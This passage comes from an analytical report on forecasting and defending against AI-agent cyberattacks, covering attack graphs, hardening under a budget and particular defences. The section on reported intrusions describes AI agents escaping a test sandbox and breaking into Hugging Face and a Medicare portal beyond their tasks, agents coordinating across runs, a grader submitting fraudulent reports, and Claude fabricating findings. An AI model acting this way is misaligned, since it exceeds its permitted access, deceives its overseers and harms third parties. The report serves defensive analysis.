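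The modellers acknowledge that keeping the factors fixed is a major weakness. They could link the factors, for instance by making the number of attacks depend on profit, but experts would then have to estimate the strength of each link, and poor estimates might make the model worse overall. They hope eventually to ask both kinds of question and use the direct answers to find where the detailed model goes wrong. They are also working on replacing the two benchmarks with richer evidence, including cyber ranges and records of real incidents.

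Nobody has yet shown which method forecasts better. Murray and colleagues argue that numerical forecasts at least make failure visible, because if a model predicts ten times the usual damage and the damage doesn't rise, the modelers have to explain why. This test is weaker for cyberattacks because estimates of the usual damage themselves differ by a factor of ten. Forecasters would learn sooner from quantities they can count, such as how many attackers use AI agents and how far into a network those agents get.

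## What reported intrusions by AI agents show

Since late 2025, companies and governments have described several real intrusions carried out mostly by AI agents. The accounts describe fairly well how far the agents got, but they rarely record how often agents tried and failed. The best-documented cases are also an odd mix of one state-linked espionage campaign, two accidents at an AI developer, and one intrusion by security researchers.

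### An espionage campaign in 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group was using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group attacked about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

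If a handful means five, the group succeeded against 17% of its targets, and with so few targets the underlying rate could be from about 6% to 35%. SaferAI's baseline of 6.4%, for a quite different kind of attack, is near the bottom of that range. But the group may have attacked some targets several times. Anthropic also spent about ten days banning accounts as it identified them, so some failures may be attacks the group couldn't finish.

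Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and later decided whether to move from reconnaissance to exploitation, whether to use stolen login details to move further into the network, and which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. At that rate, one person could supervise more than 20 such jobs at once, so needing human approval would hardly limit the number of attacks.

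The 80 to 90% figure is the agent's share of the work, not its success rate. The agent could probably have done about as well without the reviewers if they approved nearly everything, but its success rate would have been much lower if they often caught serious mistakes.

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data. It reported login details that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results carefully. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The 2025 models are now well out of date, though, and newer ones may make fewer such mistakes.

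### Two accidents at OpenAI

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. Early on June 19, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got into the Medicare statistics portal of Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or kept its access. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reports that three other government systems may also have been compromised.

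The other accident was much larger. In July, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, the exploitation benchmark described earlier, with some safeguards turned off. Starting on July 8, according to OpenAI's technical report, agents got out of the test environment and onto the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, might have material that would help with their tasks. Between July 11 and July 13, they compromised parts of the site's production systems. They ran code on 41 of the machines that process datasets, gained the equivalent of administrator control over a connected cluster of servers, and downloaded four private code repositories.

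Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before the company knew who was responsible, describes a swarm of agents that carried out many thousands of actions. The attack log has more than 17,000 events. The attack is almost certainly the unnamed case in Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, in which a swarm kept up an intrusion for several days across several trust boundaries.

Agents in separate test runs also left messages for one another, so their attempts were not independent. This can make a long chain much easier to complete. Suppose a chain crosses four boundaries and an agent has a 10% chance of getting past each one. If every agent starts from the beginning, completing the chain takes 10,000 attempts on average. If each agent can start from the furthest point any earlier agent reached, it takes about 40. A success rate measured on isolated runs would badly underestimate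 such a group's chance of completing the chain.

One of the two models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every run on AISI's Zero Energy network. OpenAI attributes most of the activity to the other, an unreleased research model, so the case provides little evidence of what GPT-5.6 Sol could have done alone.

### Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026, the security start-up Cathedral reported that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours, through business software made by other companies. Anthropic replied that the researchers had already spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software (Yildirim, 2026, *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*). If "several" means three, the whole effort took about seven times as long as the reported 12 hours.

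An attack graph of Anthropic's own software would have left out the route that worked, much like the refrigeration contractor in the Target case.

Anthropic confirms that the researchers reached limited parts of its sales, human resources and IT systems, but says they did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, the code of its AI systems or the model weights. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Washington Post's reporting, describes the dispute over what this means. Cathedral, which sells AI security tools, calls the result a wake-up call for American companies. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications, breaking some bug-bounty rules and not disclosing everything it did. Alex Stamos, security chief at another AI company, Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the Post. He thought the researchers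 had found significant problems and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better.

### How the intrusions came to light

The boundary counts below are minimums, based on what the agents are known to have reached:

| Intrusion | Duration | Boundaries crossed | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Several days for some targets | Two in the successful cases | Anthropic, which was monitoring use of its own model |
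| Medicare portal | About an hour | One | OpenAI, in a later review of old runs |
| Hugging Face | About six days, the last three inside Hugging Face | Four | Hugging Face, through AI-assisted monitoring |
| Anthropic's business systems | Under 12 hours to find a way in | One | Anthropic, which cut off access the same day |

The four boundaries in the Hugging Face case separated the test environment from the internet, the internet from the machines that process datasets, those machines' restricted programs from the underlying server, and that server from other clusters.

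OpenAI had an early chance to stop the Hugging Face breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity by agents on June 27, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. OpenAI did not learn of the breach until about a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

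The Medicare intrusion went unnoticed for much longer. OpenAI had documented it by August 12, almost two months after it happened, and emailed Services Australia on September 10, but the agency's staff did not see the email until the next day. Without OpenAI's review, there might be no public record of the intrusion.

Short intrusions may generally be harder to notice because they give defenders fewer chances. If defenders have a 5% chance of noticing each step, they will notice about 10% of two-step attacks and 64% of 20-step attacks. Equal numbers of each would then produce more than six reports of long attacks for every report of a short one. Four cases are too few to measure this effect, but it is a good reason not to assume the best-known intrusions are typical.

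### Many short chains or a few long ones

*CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026) describes further reports in November of various groups using agents for intrusions. Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says these attacks are fast and large in scale, but that the vulnerabilities the agents discover are "low sophistication and well understood". The 2025 espionage group also relied overwhelmingly on common open-source tools, even though a state backed it.

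The damage from attacks like these depends mainly on how many there are. A simple model of the expected damage is

damage = targets × share with a usable weakness × *p*ⁿ × damage per success

where *n* is the number of steps and *p* is the success rate on each. Suppose one group sends agents against 10,000 organisations, of which 2% have a well-known weakness. The attack takes two steps and does $50,000 of damage. Another group attacks 20 carefully chosen companies, all of which have some way in. Its attack takes 15 steps and does $5 million of damage. In both cases, *p* is 0.8 at first. These invented figures give the following totals:

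| Change | Many short chains | A few long chains |
|---|---|---|
| None | $6.4 million | $3.5 million |
| *p* rises from 0.8 to 0.9 | $8.1 million | $20.6 million |
| Ten times as many short attacks | $64 million | $3.5 million |

At first, the short attacks do more damage, although only about 1.3% of them succeed. If agents become more reliable, the long attacks become more damaging, because the improvement applies to 15 steps instead of two. Cheaper agents increase the damage from short attacks more, because there are many more ordinary organisations to attack than very valuable ones. AI is probably making agents both cheaper and more reliable, so a forecaster can't assume that either kind of attack will stay more harmful than the other.

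A recent sabotage campaign in France shows how much damage attackers can do by repeating an attack at many sites. On the night of October 11, they targeted the refrigeration controllers in more than 700 large shops, causing fires and food losses. The French government blames Iran and puts the losses at tens of millions of euros. Its statement, as Whitehouse quotes it, doesn't mention AI. If the losses were €50 million, they averaged only about €70,000 per shop.

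Attacks that use the same weakness tend to succeed or fail together. A new flaw in a widely used product might let thousands of attacks succeed in one night. The average damage could be the same as from independent attacks, but very bad years would be more likely. Insurers and governments may care more about those years than about the average.

Large numbers of simple attacks may help complex ones succeed. Whitehouse warns that organisations risk being overwhelmed unless they respond with strong discipline. A security team handling hundreds of routine alerts is more likely to miss the one that signals a complex attack. In that case the number of attacks affects the success rate, and a model that multiplies the two as if they were independent will underestimate the damage.

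The same attacker may use both approaches. Irregular scored the difficulty of a ten-step scenario that MITRE had based on a Russian espionage group's methods. In the scenario's opening phase, the attackers target many victims and quickly take whatever they can reach. They then decide which victims are worth a longer intrusion. If agents make the opening phase easier, attackers will have more footholds to choose from, and long intrusions could become more common even if agents get no better at the later steps.

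The hardest step in this scenario scored only 3.4 out of 10 for difficulty, a level that Irregular thinks a newcomer to security research could usually manage. The whole scenario scored 5.4, partly because coordinating ten steps is hard. So an agent could carry out a serious attack using only simple, well-understood methods if it can combine them reliably.

### Why the data are thin

Nobody has published a count of attempts for any large set of real attacks by AI agents. OpenAI says the agents in the Hugging Face case also made various unsuccessful attempts, but not how many. The zero-day record has the same gap because failures are mostly invisible. Without these counts, SaferAI had to estimate how many attackers there are and how often they try.

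OpenAI's own list of incidents can't be used to calculate how often agents' intrusion attempts succeed. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the company had described 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, most of them from May or June. Some were not intrusions, such as one in which an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about its findings. OpenAI found the Medicare case in a review that covered "billions" of training and evaluation runs, but dividing 19 by that number would not give a success rate, because most of the agents presumably never tried to break into anything.

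The size of the review matters for forecasts of accidents. If one run in 100 million ended in an intrusion, two billion runs would produce 20 intrusions. SaferAI's formula starts with the number of attackers, but in OpenAI's two accidents nobody had decided to attack the victims. Forecasters would need to estimate such accidents separately, from the number of runs and the chance that a run causes one.

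Most of the available information also comes from organisations with an interest in how people see it. Anthropic's 2025 report argues that defenders should use AI, which Anthropic sells. Cathedral benefits if its findings look alarming, while Anthropic benefits if they look minor. The facts both companies agree on, such as the entry through outside software, are therefore more reliable than either company's view of how much the findings matter.

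How autonomously the agents acted is often just as unclear. OpenAI says the Hugging Face intrusion was unintended, so no person was directing the agents towards that target. In the espionage campaign, people approved the important decisions. It isn't clear how much Cathedral's researchers steered their agents, or how much human help the groups in Whitehouse's summary had. A single success rate for "AI agents" across these cases would mix very different levels of human involvement.

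AI developers can also see only the attacks that use their own services. Anthropic could not see what the espionage group might have done with other companies' models. A catalogue entry for Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report lists 37 labels for actors, some of which may not be intruders, but the list doesn't show how many organisations they attacked. Someone who runs a downloadable model on their own computers leaves no record with any developer. When Hugging Face first described its intrusion, it could not tell whether the attacker had used such a model, and it found out only because OpenAI contacted it.

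Developers could still fill part of the gap, because they have logs of what agents did on their services, including failed attempts. They could publish how many targets each group attacked, how many boundaries the agents crossed and where the agents stopped. For the 2025 campaign, even an exact number instead of "a handful" would have helped.

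## Choosing which link to break

A defender with a limited budget can use an attack graph to compare defences before paying for any of them. On a small graph, the defender can simply change one number, recalculate the attacker's chance of success and see how far it falls. A large network allows so many combinations of defences that finding the best one is a hard mathematical problem.

### Comparing defences on one graph

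In the invented network described earlier, an attacker gets in by route A (0.4) or route B (0.3) and then has to complete step C (0.5) and step D (0.8). The whole attack succeeds with probability 0.232. Different defences would change that figure as follows:

| Defence | Whole attack | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.232 | – |
| Halve the success rate of C, or of D | 0.116 | 50% |
| Halve the success rate of route A | 0.176 | 24% |
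| Halve the success rate of route B | 0.196 | 16% |
| Close route A | 0.12 | 48% |
| Close route B | 0.16 | 31% |
| Close both routes | 0 | 100% |

Every successful attack goes through C and D, so halving the success probability of either one halves the overall probability of success. Halving route A's probability does less because A makes a difference only when B fails. With more routes, each one matters less. If an attacker had five independent routes, each with a 0.3 probability of success, closing one would reduce the risk by only about 9%.

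Cost can reverse this order. Halving C lowers the attacker's chance by 0.116, and closing route A lowers it by 0.112. If halving C costs $50,000, closing route A is better value at any price below about $48,000. Closing route A could easily cost less than that if it is a remote-access service that nobody uses, while halving C could cost much more because it means redesigning the network.

The value of a defence also depends on which others are in place. Closing A and B separately would lower the probability by 0.112 and 0.072, a total of 0.184, but closing both lowers it by the full 0.232 because the attacker has no route left. For successive steps, the combined reduction is smaller than the sum. Halving C or D alone lowers the probability by 0.116, but halving both lowers it by only 0.174. A list that gives each defence a single score can't show either effect.

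### Cut sets and choke points

A cut set is a group of steps that includes at least one step from every path to the attacker's goal, so blocking the whole group stops the attack. The minimal cut sets in the invented network are C alone, D alone, and A together with B. C and D are choke points in the strictest sense, because every path goes through both.

*Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* (Jha, Sheyner and Wing, 2002) calls such a group a critical set and looks for the smallest one. In its example network, the attacker has four kinds of attack step. Three are indispensable, so removing any one of them stops the attack. Without the fourth, the attacker can still reach the goal but will set off an alarm.

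Administrators remove steps indirectly, by installing patches, changing firewall rules and withdrawing permissions, and one such measure may block several steps. Jha and colleagues therefore first find a small set of steps whose removal makes the network safe, then find a small set of measures that blocks those steps.

### Hardening on a budget

Minimum-cost hardening means finding the cheapest set of measures that blocks every path. If the defender can't afford that set, the goal becomes the largest reduction in risk for the money available. An obvious method is to buy whatever gives the largest reduction per dollar, recalculate, and repeat until the money runs out.

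This method can miss the best plan even on a tiny graph. Suppose the defender has $100,000. Halving C and halving D cost $50,000 each, closing route A costs $60,000, and closing route B costs $40,000. Halving C and halving D are the best value individually, so the defender buys both and leaves the attacker a 5.8% chance of success. Closing both routes for the same $100,000 would have left the attacker no chance, at least according to the graph.

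Albanese, Jajodia and Noel (2012), in *Time-efficient and cost-effective network hardening using attack graphs*, object that earlier methods priced each measure independently, when patching many machines may cost nearly the same as patching one. A defender who prices 500 identical patches separately could wrongly conclude that a cheap, broad fix is unaffordable. Albanese and colleagues also point out that searching for exact solutions doesn't scale to large networks.

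### Why the exact answer is hard to find

To check a plan, the program deletes the steps that the plan blocks and tests whether the attacker can still reach the goal, which takes time proportional to the size of the graph. Finding the smallest plan is much harder because even 40 possible measures allow about a trillion combinations.

Finding the cheapest way to separate the attacker from the goal in a graph is hard because the same attack step can appear in many places, and each measure may block a different selection of steps. If a defender could cut each connection separately, at a fixed price, standard algorithms would quickly find the answer. Jha and colleagues proved that the problem is equivalent to the minimum hitting set problem, which is to find the fewest items that include at least one from each of many lists. Here each list is a combination of steps that completes the attack.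 The problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly.

They proposed a greedy approximation. The program picks the step that appears in the most combinations, removes it, and repeats until no attack remains. The resulting set is at most *H* times as large as the smallest possible one, where

*H* = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*m*

and *m* is the largest number of combinations that any one step appears in. If *m* is 1,000, *H* is about 7.5, and if *m* is a million, *H* is about 14.4. The greedy set may be much closer to the best than that, but the guarantee is too loose to reassure someone paying for each measure.

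Limiting the defender to a few blocked connections doesn't make the problem easy either. *Practical Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2021) studies attack graphs of Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions. Its hardness proof suggests that no algorithm can make the difficulty depend only on how many connections the defender may block. Trying every choice of 10 connections out of 1,000 would mean checking about 2.6 × 10²³ options. *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2022) reaches a similar result for defenders who choose at random among several blocking plans, so that the attacker can't be sure which connections are open.

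Approximations have limits too. *Hardness and Approximation for Network Flow Interdiction* (Chestnut and Zenklusen, 2015) studies how to use limited resources to reduce the flow through a network, a problem closely related to hardening on a budget. Its algorithm guarantees a result within a factor of 2(*n* − 1) of the best, where *n* is the number of nodes. For 1,000 nodes that factor is 1,998, so the guarantee is of little practical use.

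*Enhancing Network Resilience through Machine Learning-powered Graph Combinatorial Optimization* (2023) proves that calculating the attacker's exact chance of success under a single plan can also be intractable for graphs whose connections fail at random. These are worst-case results, though, and the exact Bayesian methods described earlier handled graphs with hundreds of nodes. The probabilities are usually so rough that the mathematically best plan may not be the best in reality. A defender would probably gain more from checking whether a good plan stays good when the probabilities change than from searching for a perfect one.

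### Detection over a chain

Detection gives an attack another way to end. At each step the attacker may fail, or may succeed but get noticed. Statisticians call these competing risks, because whichever comes first decides the outcome. If defenders have a probability *d* of noticing each step, independently, the chance that an attacker completes *n* steps unnoticed is

*U* = (1 − *d*)ⁿ

With *d* at 2% and 32 steps, *U* is 0.98³², or about 52%. Doubling *d* to 4% reduces *U* to 27%, roughly the same benefit as halving the success rate at a choke point. The defender doesn't need to know which route the attacker will take, provided the monitoring covers all of them. The attack in the invented network is much shorter, with at most four attempts at steps, so a *d* of 2% would lower the 0.232 by less than a tenth of its value.

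Noticing an attack doesn't stop it unless someone responds. If staff act on only half of the alerts, the 32-step attacker gets through 72% of the time instead of 52%. If nobody acts, as at Target, the alerts make no difference. Late alerts may not help either. If responding takes as long as 12 of the attacker's steps, only alerts from the first 20 steps come in time, and the attacker gets through 67% of the time.

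Detection also makes retries riskier for the attacker. Suppose an agent can try each step as often as it likes, but defenders have a 2% chance of noticing each try and shut the attack down when they do. An agent that succeeds on 90% of its tries would complete a 32-step attack 49% of the time, compared with 28% for an agent that succeeds on half of its tries. On a cyber range with no defenders, both agents would eventually finish every run.

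These calculations assume that defenders have an independent chance of detecting the attacker at each step, but a tool that misses the attacker's software once may miss it every time. Making the tool more sensitive can backfire by causing more false alarms, which Jha and colleagues note often lead administrators to turn detection systems off entirely.

### Looking for the stages that AI makes cheaper

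An attack graph shows which steps matter at today's success rates. The Google DeepMind framework is instead meant to identify the stages where AI might reduce attackers' costs most, so that defenders can prepare. Rodriguez and colleagues started with incident data and more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, and chose seven typical attack chains, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks. They then identified the bottlenecks in each chain, tested an AI model on the skills those bottlenecks require, and proposed scoring the model by how much it would lower the attacker's costs.

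To check the bottlenecks, ten offensive security experts at Google estimated what it would cost to repeat 13 major attacks, including the Target breach. They assumed that a Google security expert of median skill would do the work without AI. A phase counted as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of an attack's total resources:

| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
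|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 of 13 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 of 13 | 19% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 of 13 | 18% |
| Exploitation | 4 of 13 | 10% |
| Delivery | 4 of 13 | 8% |
| Command and control | 3 of 13 | 6% |
| Installation | 2 of 13 | 3% |

If AI made weaponization free, an attack with these average costs would cost 36% less, and the same budget would pay for about 1.6 times as many attacks. Making installation free would save only 3%. A model that is moderately useful for weaponization may therefore matter more than one that excels at installation.

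The estimates come from a small group at one company, and the attacks were chosen for their exceptional impact. Removing a single case, the 2020 SolarWinds espionage campaign, also lowers the average cost of actions on objectives from $525,000 to $16,500, and its share from 18% to 11%.

The stage that takes the most resources to carry out may not be the best one to block. Weaponization happens on the attacker's computers, where the victim can't see or interrupt it. An AI developer can act at that stage by refusing requests or banning accounts, while the victim has to make it harder indirectly, for example by using software with fewer flaws, or stop the attack at a later stage. The framework therefore suits developers and governments deciding what to watch for, but a company deciding which of its servers to protect still needs a map of its network.

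### Ranking single vulnerabilities

Most organisations can start by ranking a list of their vulnerabilities, which is simpler than building a graph. They can rank by severity, by EPSS or by whether anyone has exploited the flaw, and can look up all three without modelling the network. The case for ranking by exploitation is that attackers use so few flaws. Whitehouse quotes a 2026 analysis that found confirmed exploitation of 3,769 of 253,912 recorded vulnerabilities, or about 1.5%.

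The number of exploited vulnerabilities is more reliable than the percentage. In November, *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) counted 3,690 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation in a database of 418,263, or about 0.9%. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploitation, does not calculate this percentage because the total grows partly as more organisations become able to register vulnerabilities. CISA's catalogue is narrower, with 1,766 entries on the same date.

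Severity scores alone are a poor guide to which flaws to patch. Patching everything rated 7 or higher would cover 57% of all vulnerabilities, and attackers have been seen using only 2.3% of those, according to Mondoo's *State of Vulnerabilities 2026* (2026). It would also miss 188 of 1,733 exploited vulnerabilities (11%), which scored below 7, according to Heaton's *99% of critical vulnerabilities are never exploited by anyone* (2026). Some flaws also lack an up-to-date official analysis. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) reports that the US national database had given low priority to adding details for 94,568 of its 332,207 entries.

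Mondoo, which sells security software, says that combining EPSS with CISA's catalogue cuts patching work by 95% while covering 63% of the vulnerabilities likely to be exploited. But the combination often gives little warning. In a study Mondoo cites, fewer than 20% of exploited vulnerabilities had an EPSS score of 0.5 or more before they entered the catalogue.

Lists of known exploitation have an even more basic timing problem, because a vulnerability can appear on them only after someone has been attacked. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) counted 884 vulnerabilities with first evidence of exploitation in 2025, and attackers had used 29% of them on or before the day of publication. Exploitation starts within a week of disclosure in 71% of cases (Pogorelec, 2026). Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that the median time to patch has risen from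 32 to 43 days. An organisation that patches at that speed needs defences at later steps that work whichever flaw the attacker used to get in.

A list of flaws also doesn't show where each one fits in a chain. In *Counting vulnerabilities tells you almost nothing about risk* (2026), Heaton compares the Linux kernel with FortiOS, the software on Fortinet's firewalls. The kernel has 15,006 recorded flaws, 33 of them known to be exploited, while FortiOS has 284, with 24 known to be exploited. Many of the kernel flaws are useful only to an attacker who is already inside, while firewall flaws can let an attacker in. The kernel boundary still matters despite its low exploitation rate, because many browser chains have to cross it.

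Patching one flaw at such a boundary may barely help if the attacker has others. In the earlier example of 13 sandbox escapes, each with an independent 20% chance of becoming a working exploit, fixing one lowers the attacker's chance of getting through from 95% to 93%. A defence that made every escape half as likely to work would lower it to 75%. A graph would show defenders that the boundary itself needs strengthening, which they could miss if they worked from a vulnerability list of 13 urgent patches.

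Many attacks don't begin with a vulnerability. Rapid7 (2026) traced 43.9% of the incidents it handled in 2025 to valid accounts without multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity), and only 24.6% to an exploited vulnerability. In the Verizon data that Tenable describes, exploitation was the most common way in, but accounted for only 31% of breaches. Even a perfect vulnerability ranking would leave open the routes attackers used in most of the cases in either data set.

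But a graph can take a lot of work to build, and a company with an unpatched firewall that attackers are already exploiting doesn't need one to know what to fix. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) recommends that Microsoft's customers rank each vulnerability by its likelihood of exploitation, its exposure and its potential blast radius, meaning how far the damage could spread. Exposure and blast radius are rough substitutes for a flaw's position in the graph. Ranking flaws this way seems a sensible start for an organisation that can't model its whole network, though it leaves out stolen passwords.

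### Testing the advice

As with Schneier's safe, the benefit of blocking a route depends on the attacker's next best one. In Sheyner and colleagues' example, an extra monitor cut the attacker's chance of going undetected from 0.2 to 0.025. Their assumed rates imply that the monitor cut the chance on the attacker's original route, through a second machine, to 0.005. The attacker would therefore switch to a direct route, previously less attractive, where the chance is 0.025. A defender who assumed that the attacker would keep to the original route would underestimate the chance of an undetected attack by a factor of five.

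A capable attacker can also change plans during the attack. In *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (2026), the attacker may give up on one group of defences after a failure, try elsewhere and come back later. Finding the attacker's best strategy is NP-hard when the graph mixes certain kinds of AND and OR structure. Real attackers won't solve that problem exactly, so a model that assumes they do gives a cautious estimate rather than a prediction.

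A route missing from the model can reverse the ranking of two plans. In the budget example, closing A and B left no chance of a successful attack, while halving C and D left a 5.8% chance. If we add the forgotten phone scam from the earlier example, which gets the attacker in with probability 0.5, closing A and B leaves a 20% chance and halving C and D leaves 7.9%. Defences near the target also protect against entry routes that nobody thought of, which is a good reason to prefer them when two plans look about equally effective.

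Graphs may also go out of date faster. Monthly vulnerability disclosures doubled in 2026, and half of the flaws AI discovers let an attacker run code remotely, according to Markovic's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), which covers Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). Under those conditions, a plan that depends on one route staying closed needs frequent checking.

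Finally, a step that is expensive for people may be cheap for AI. In *FORGE* (2026), AI agents at least triggered 409 of 603 known vulnerabilities in purpose-built test applications, at an average cost of $1.50 per vulnerability. They gained full control in only 33 cases, and known flaws in small test programs are much easier targets than a defended company. But if weaponization did become almost free, then by the Google experts' estimates exploitation's share of the total cost would rise from 10% to 15% and delivery's from 8% to 13%, making delivery a bottleneck on average.

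The stages where AI helps most can change quickly too. When Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, it succeeded on 40% of operational security challenges, which include evading detection, but on only 6% of vulnerability exploitation challenges. By contrast, avoiding detection was GPT-6 Astra's weakest skill in Irregular's 2026 tests. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but a defender who planned around the 2025 Gemini results would have expected AI agents to be stealthy and poor at exploitation. The newer results favour spending more on detection and response, at least until agents become stealthier.

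## How well particular defences break chains

Forecasters can use an attack graph to estimate how much it would help to halve a step's success rate, but they need measurements to know whether any product or policy would halve it. Few such measurements exist for most defences. The best data are on login protections and memory-safe code. For other defences, the evidence is mostly indirect, such as which devices attackers avoid.

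### Internet exposure

Taking a service off the internet removes the first step of every attack path that starts at that service, including paths through flaws nobody has found yet. The British agency NCSC published its advice after the Zero Energy results in a December 1, 2026 blog post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the advice's first priority is to remove internet access from anything that doesn't need it and to put many other systems behind a login service or a company VPN (a private encrypted connection).

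Organisations should know which of their systems remain exposed, maintain them quickly enough, and be able to spot suspicious activity on them, isolate them and recover them. If they can't scan, patch or monitor a system, they should plan to replace or remove it, and assume in the meantime that it may already be compromised.

The cyber insurer Coalition reported in 2024 that customers with internet-facing Cisco ASA firewalls were nearly five times as likely to make a claim as those without, and customers with internet-facing Fortinet devices were about twice as likely. Exposure may not have caused all of these differences, since companies that own such devices may also be larger or more attractive to attackers.

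Putting services behind a VPN carries its own risk, because the VPN is also exposed to the internet. Suppose a company has ten exposed services, each with an independent 2% chance of letting an attacker in over a year. The chance that at least one does is 18%. Putting all ten behind a VPN with a 5% chance of failure is a clear improvement. But a badly maintained VPN could be riskier than the services it protects, especially since state espionage groups already concentrate on VPN products.

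The NCSC accepts that its advice isn't new. It says it is "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British companies' networks, particularly those that fall short of NCSC security standards. It also warns against treating Zero Energy as proof that AI can reliably defeat any hardened organisation. It expects freely downloadable models to reach comparable ability during 2027, and thinks any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date (KBY Technologies).

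### Patching and its delay

A patch removes a link from a chain, but only on machines that have installed it. The vendor has to write and test the fix. The customer then has to learn about it, work out which machines need it, check that it doesn't break anything, and often wait until those machines can restart. Old systems may never get a patch. *WHEN AI SAFETY BECOMES A COMPETITIVE MOAT* cites Verizon's finding that in 2025 companies fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities in CISA's catalogue, which lists vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use.

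The NCSC now asks organisations to patch internet-facing systems "within hours (rather than days)". To see how much this could matter, suppose each machine has the same chance of getting its patch on any given day. The share still unpatched after *t* days is then 2^(−*t*/*m*), where *m* is the median time to patch:

| Median time to patch | Unpatched after 1 day | Unpatched after 7 days |
|---|---|---|
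| 43 days, the Verizon median | 98% | 89% |
| 7 days | 91% | 50% |
| 1 day | 50% | 1% |
| 6 hours | 6% | Almost none |

Most exploitation of new flaws starts within a week of disclosure, so cutting the median time to patch from 43 days to 7 would still leave half the machines vulnerable for that week. A published fix also helps attackers find the flaw. If a company can't cut the median to about a day, it may do better to take the system offline until it is patched.

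Faster patching can create its own risks. The Financial Stability Board, which monitors threats to the world's financial system for the G20 countries, warned their finance ministers in an August letter that the most advanced AI could change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk (FSB, 2026). Whitehouse quotes the board's advice to prepare for more vulnerabilities and faster patching, which could cause operational problems if firms can't adapt how they test changes and recover from failures. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (Martin, 2026) reports that the board's chair, Andrew Bailey, also asked firms to prepare for disruption at many of them at once.

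A faulty update can itself cause a serious outage. In July 2024 an update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The number of patches matters as well as how quickly they are installed. If each update has a 0.5% chance of causing a serious outage, a bank that installs 50 a year has a 22% chance of at least one, and a bank that installs 400 has an 87% chance. Organizations usually reduce this risk by updating a few machines first and the rest some hours later, which is slower than patching everything at once but still far quicker than 43 days.

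The two bodies' advice is compatible if "within hours" applies mainly to the internet-facing edge of the network. A company can usually risk rushing a patch onto a firewall that has a spare. It should take more care patching the system that settles its payments, provided an attacker has to get past several other barriers to reach it.

### Browser sandboxes and site isolation

A sandbox forces an attacker who controls the browser's rendering engine to find another link in the chain, though it doesn't make the engine itself harder to exploit. Only 13 of the 62 Chrome flaws from Anthropic's research model were sandbox escapes, so an attacker with one of the other 49 would presumably still need an escape to take over the computer.

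How much a sandbox helps depends on what the code inside it can still access. Sandboxing added little in the old iPhone chains that went straight from the sandbox to the kernel, and the escapes Google identified in 2025 also went through parts of the operating system or hardware. Further progress therefore probably depends on blocking the browser's access to more of those parts.

Site isolation adds a link to the chain for an attacker who wants data from the user's email or bank rather than control of the computer. Nobody seems to have published how often either defence stops a real attack, because an attacker who fails to escape a sandbox rarely leaves evidence.

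### Memory-safe code and hardware protection

Many links in browser and kernel chains depend on memory-safety flaws, in which a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't. Languages such as C and C++ rely on the programmer to prevent these errors. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of them automatically, so rewriting a component in Rust can remove many possible links before anyone finds them.

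Android is the best-measured case. Google's Android team reported that memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of the system's vulnerabilities in 2019 to less than 20% in 2025. The yearly number also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, so the share did not fall only because other flaws became more common. The team also found one potential memory-safety flaw in about five million lines of Rust, or about 0.2 per million, compared with roughly 1,000 per million lines of C and C++. Differences in the age of the code and how long people have been searching it may explain some of that gap, but they seem unlikely to explain a difference of several thousandfold.

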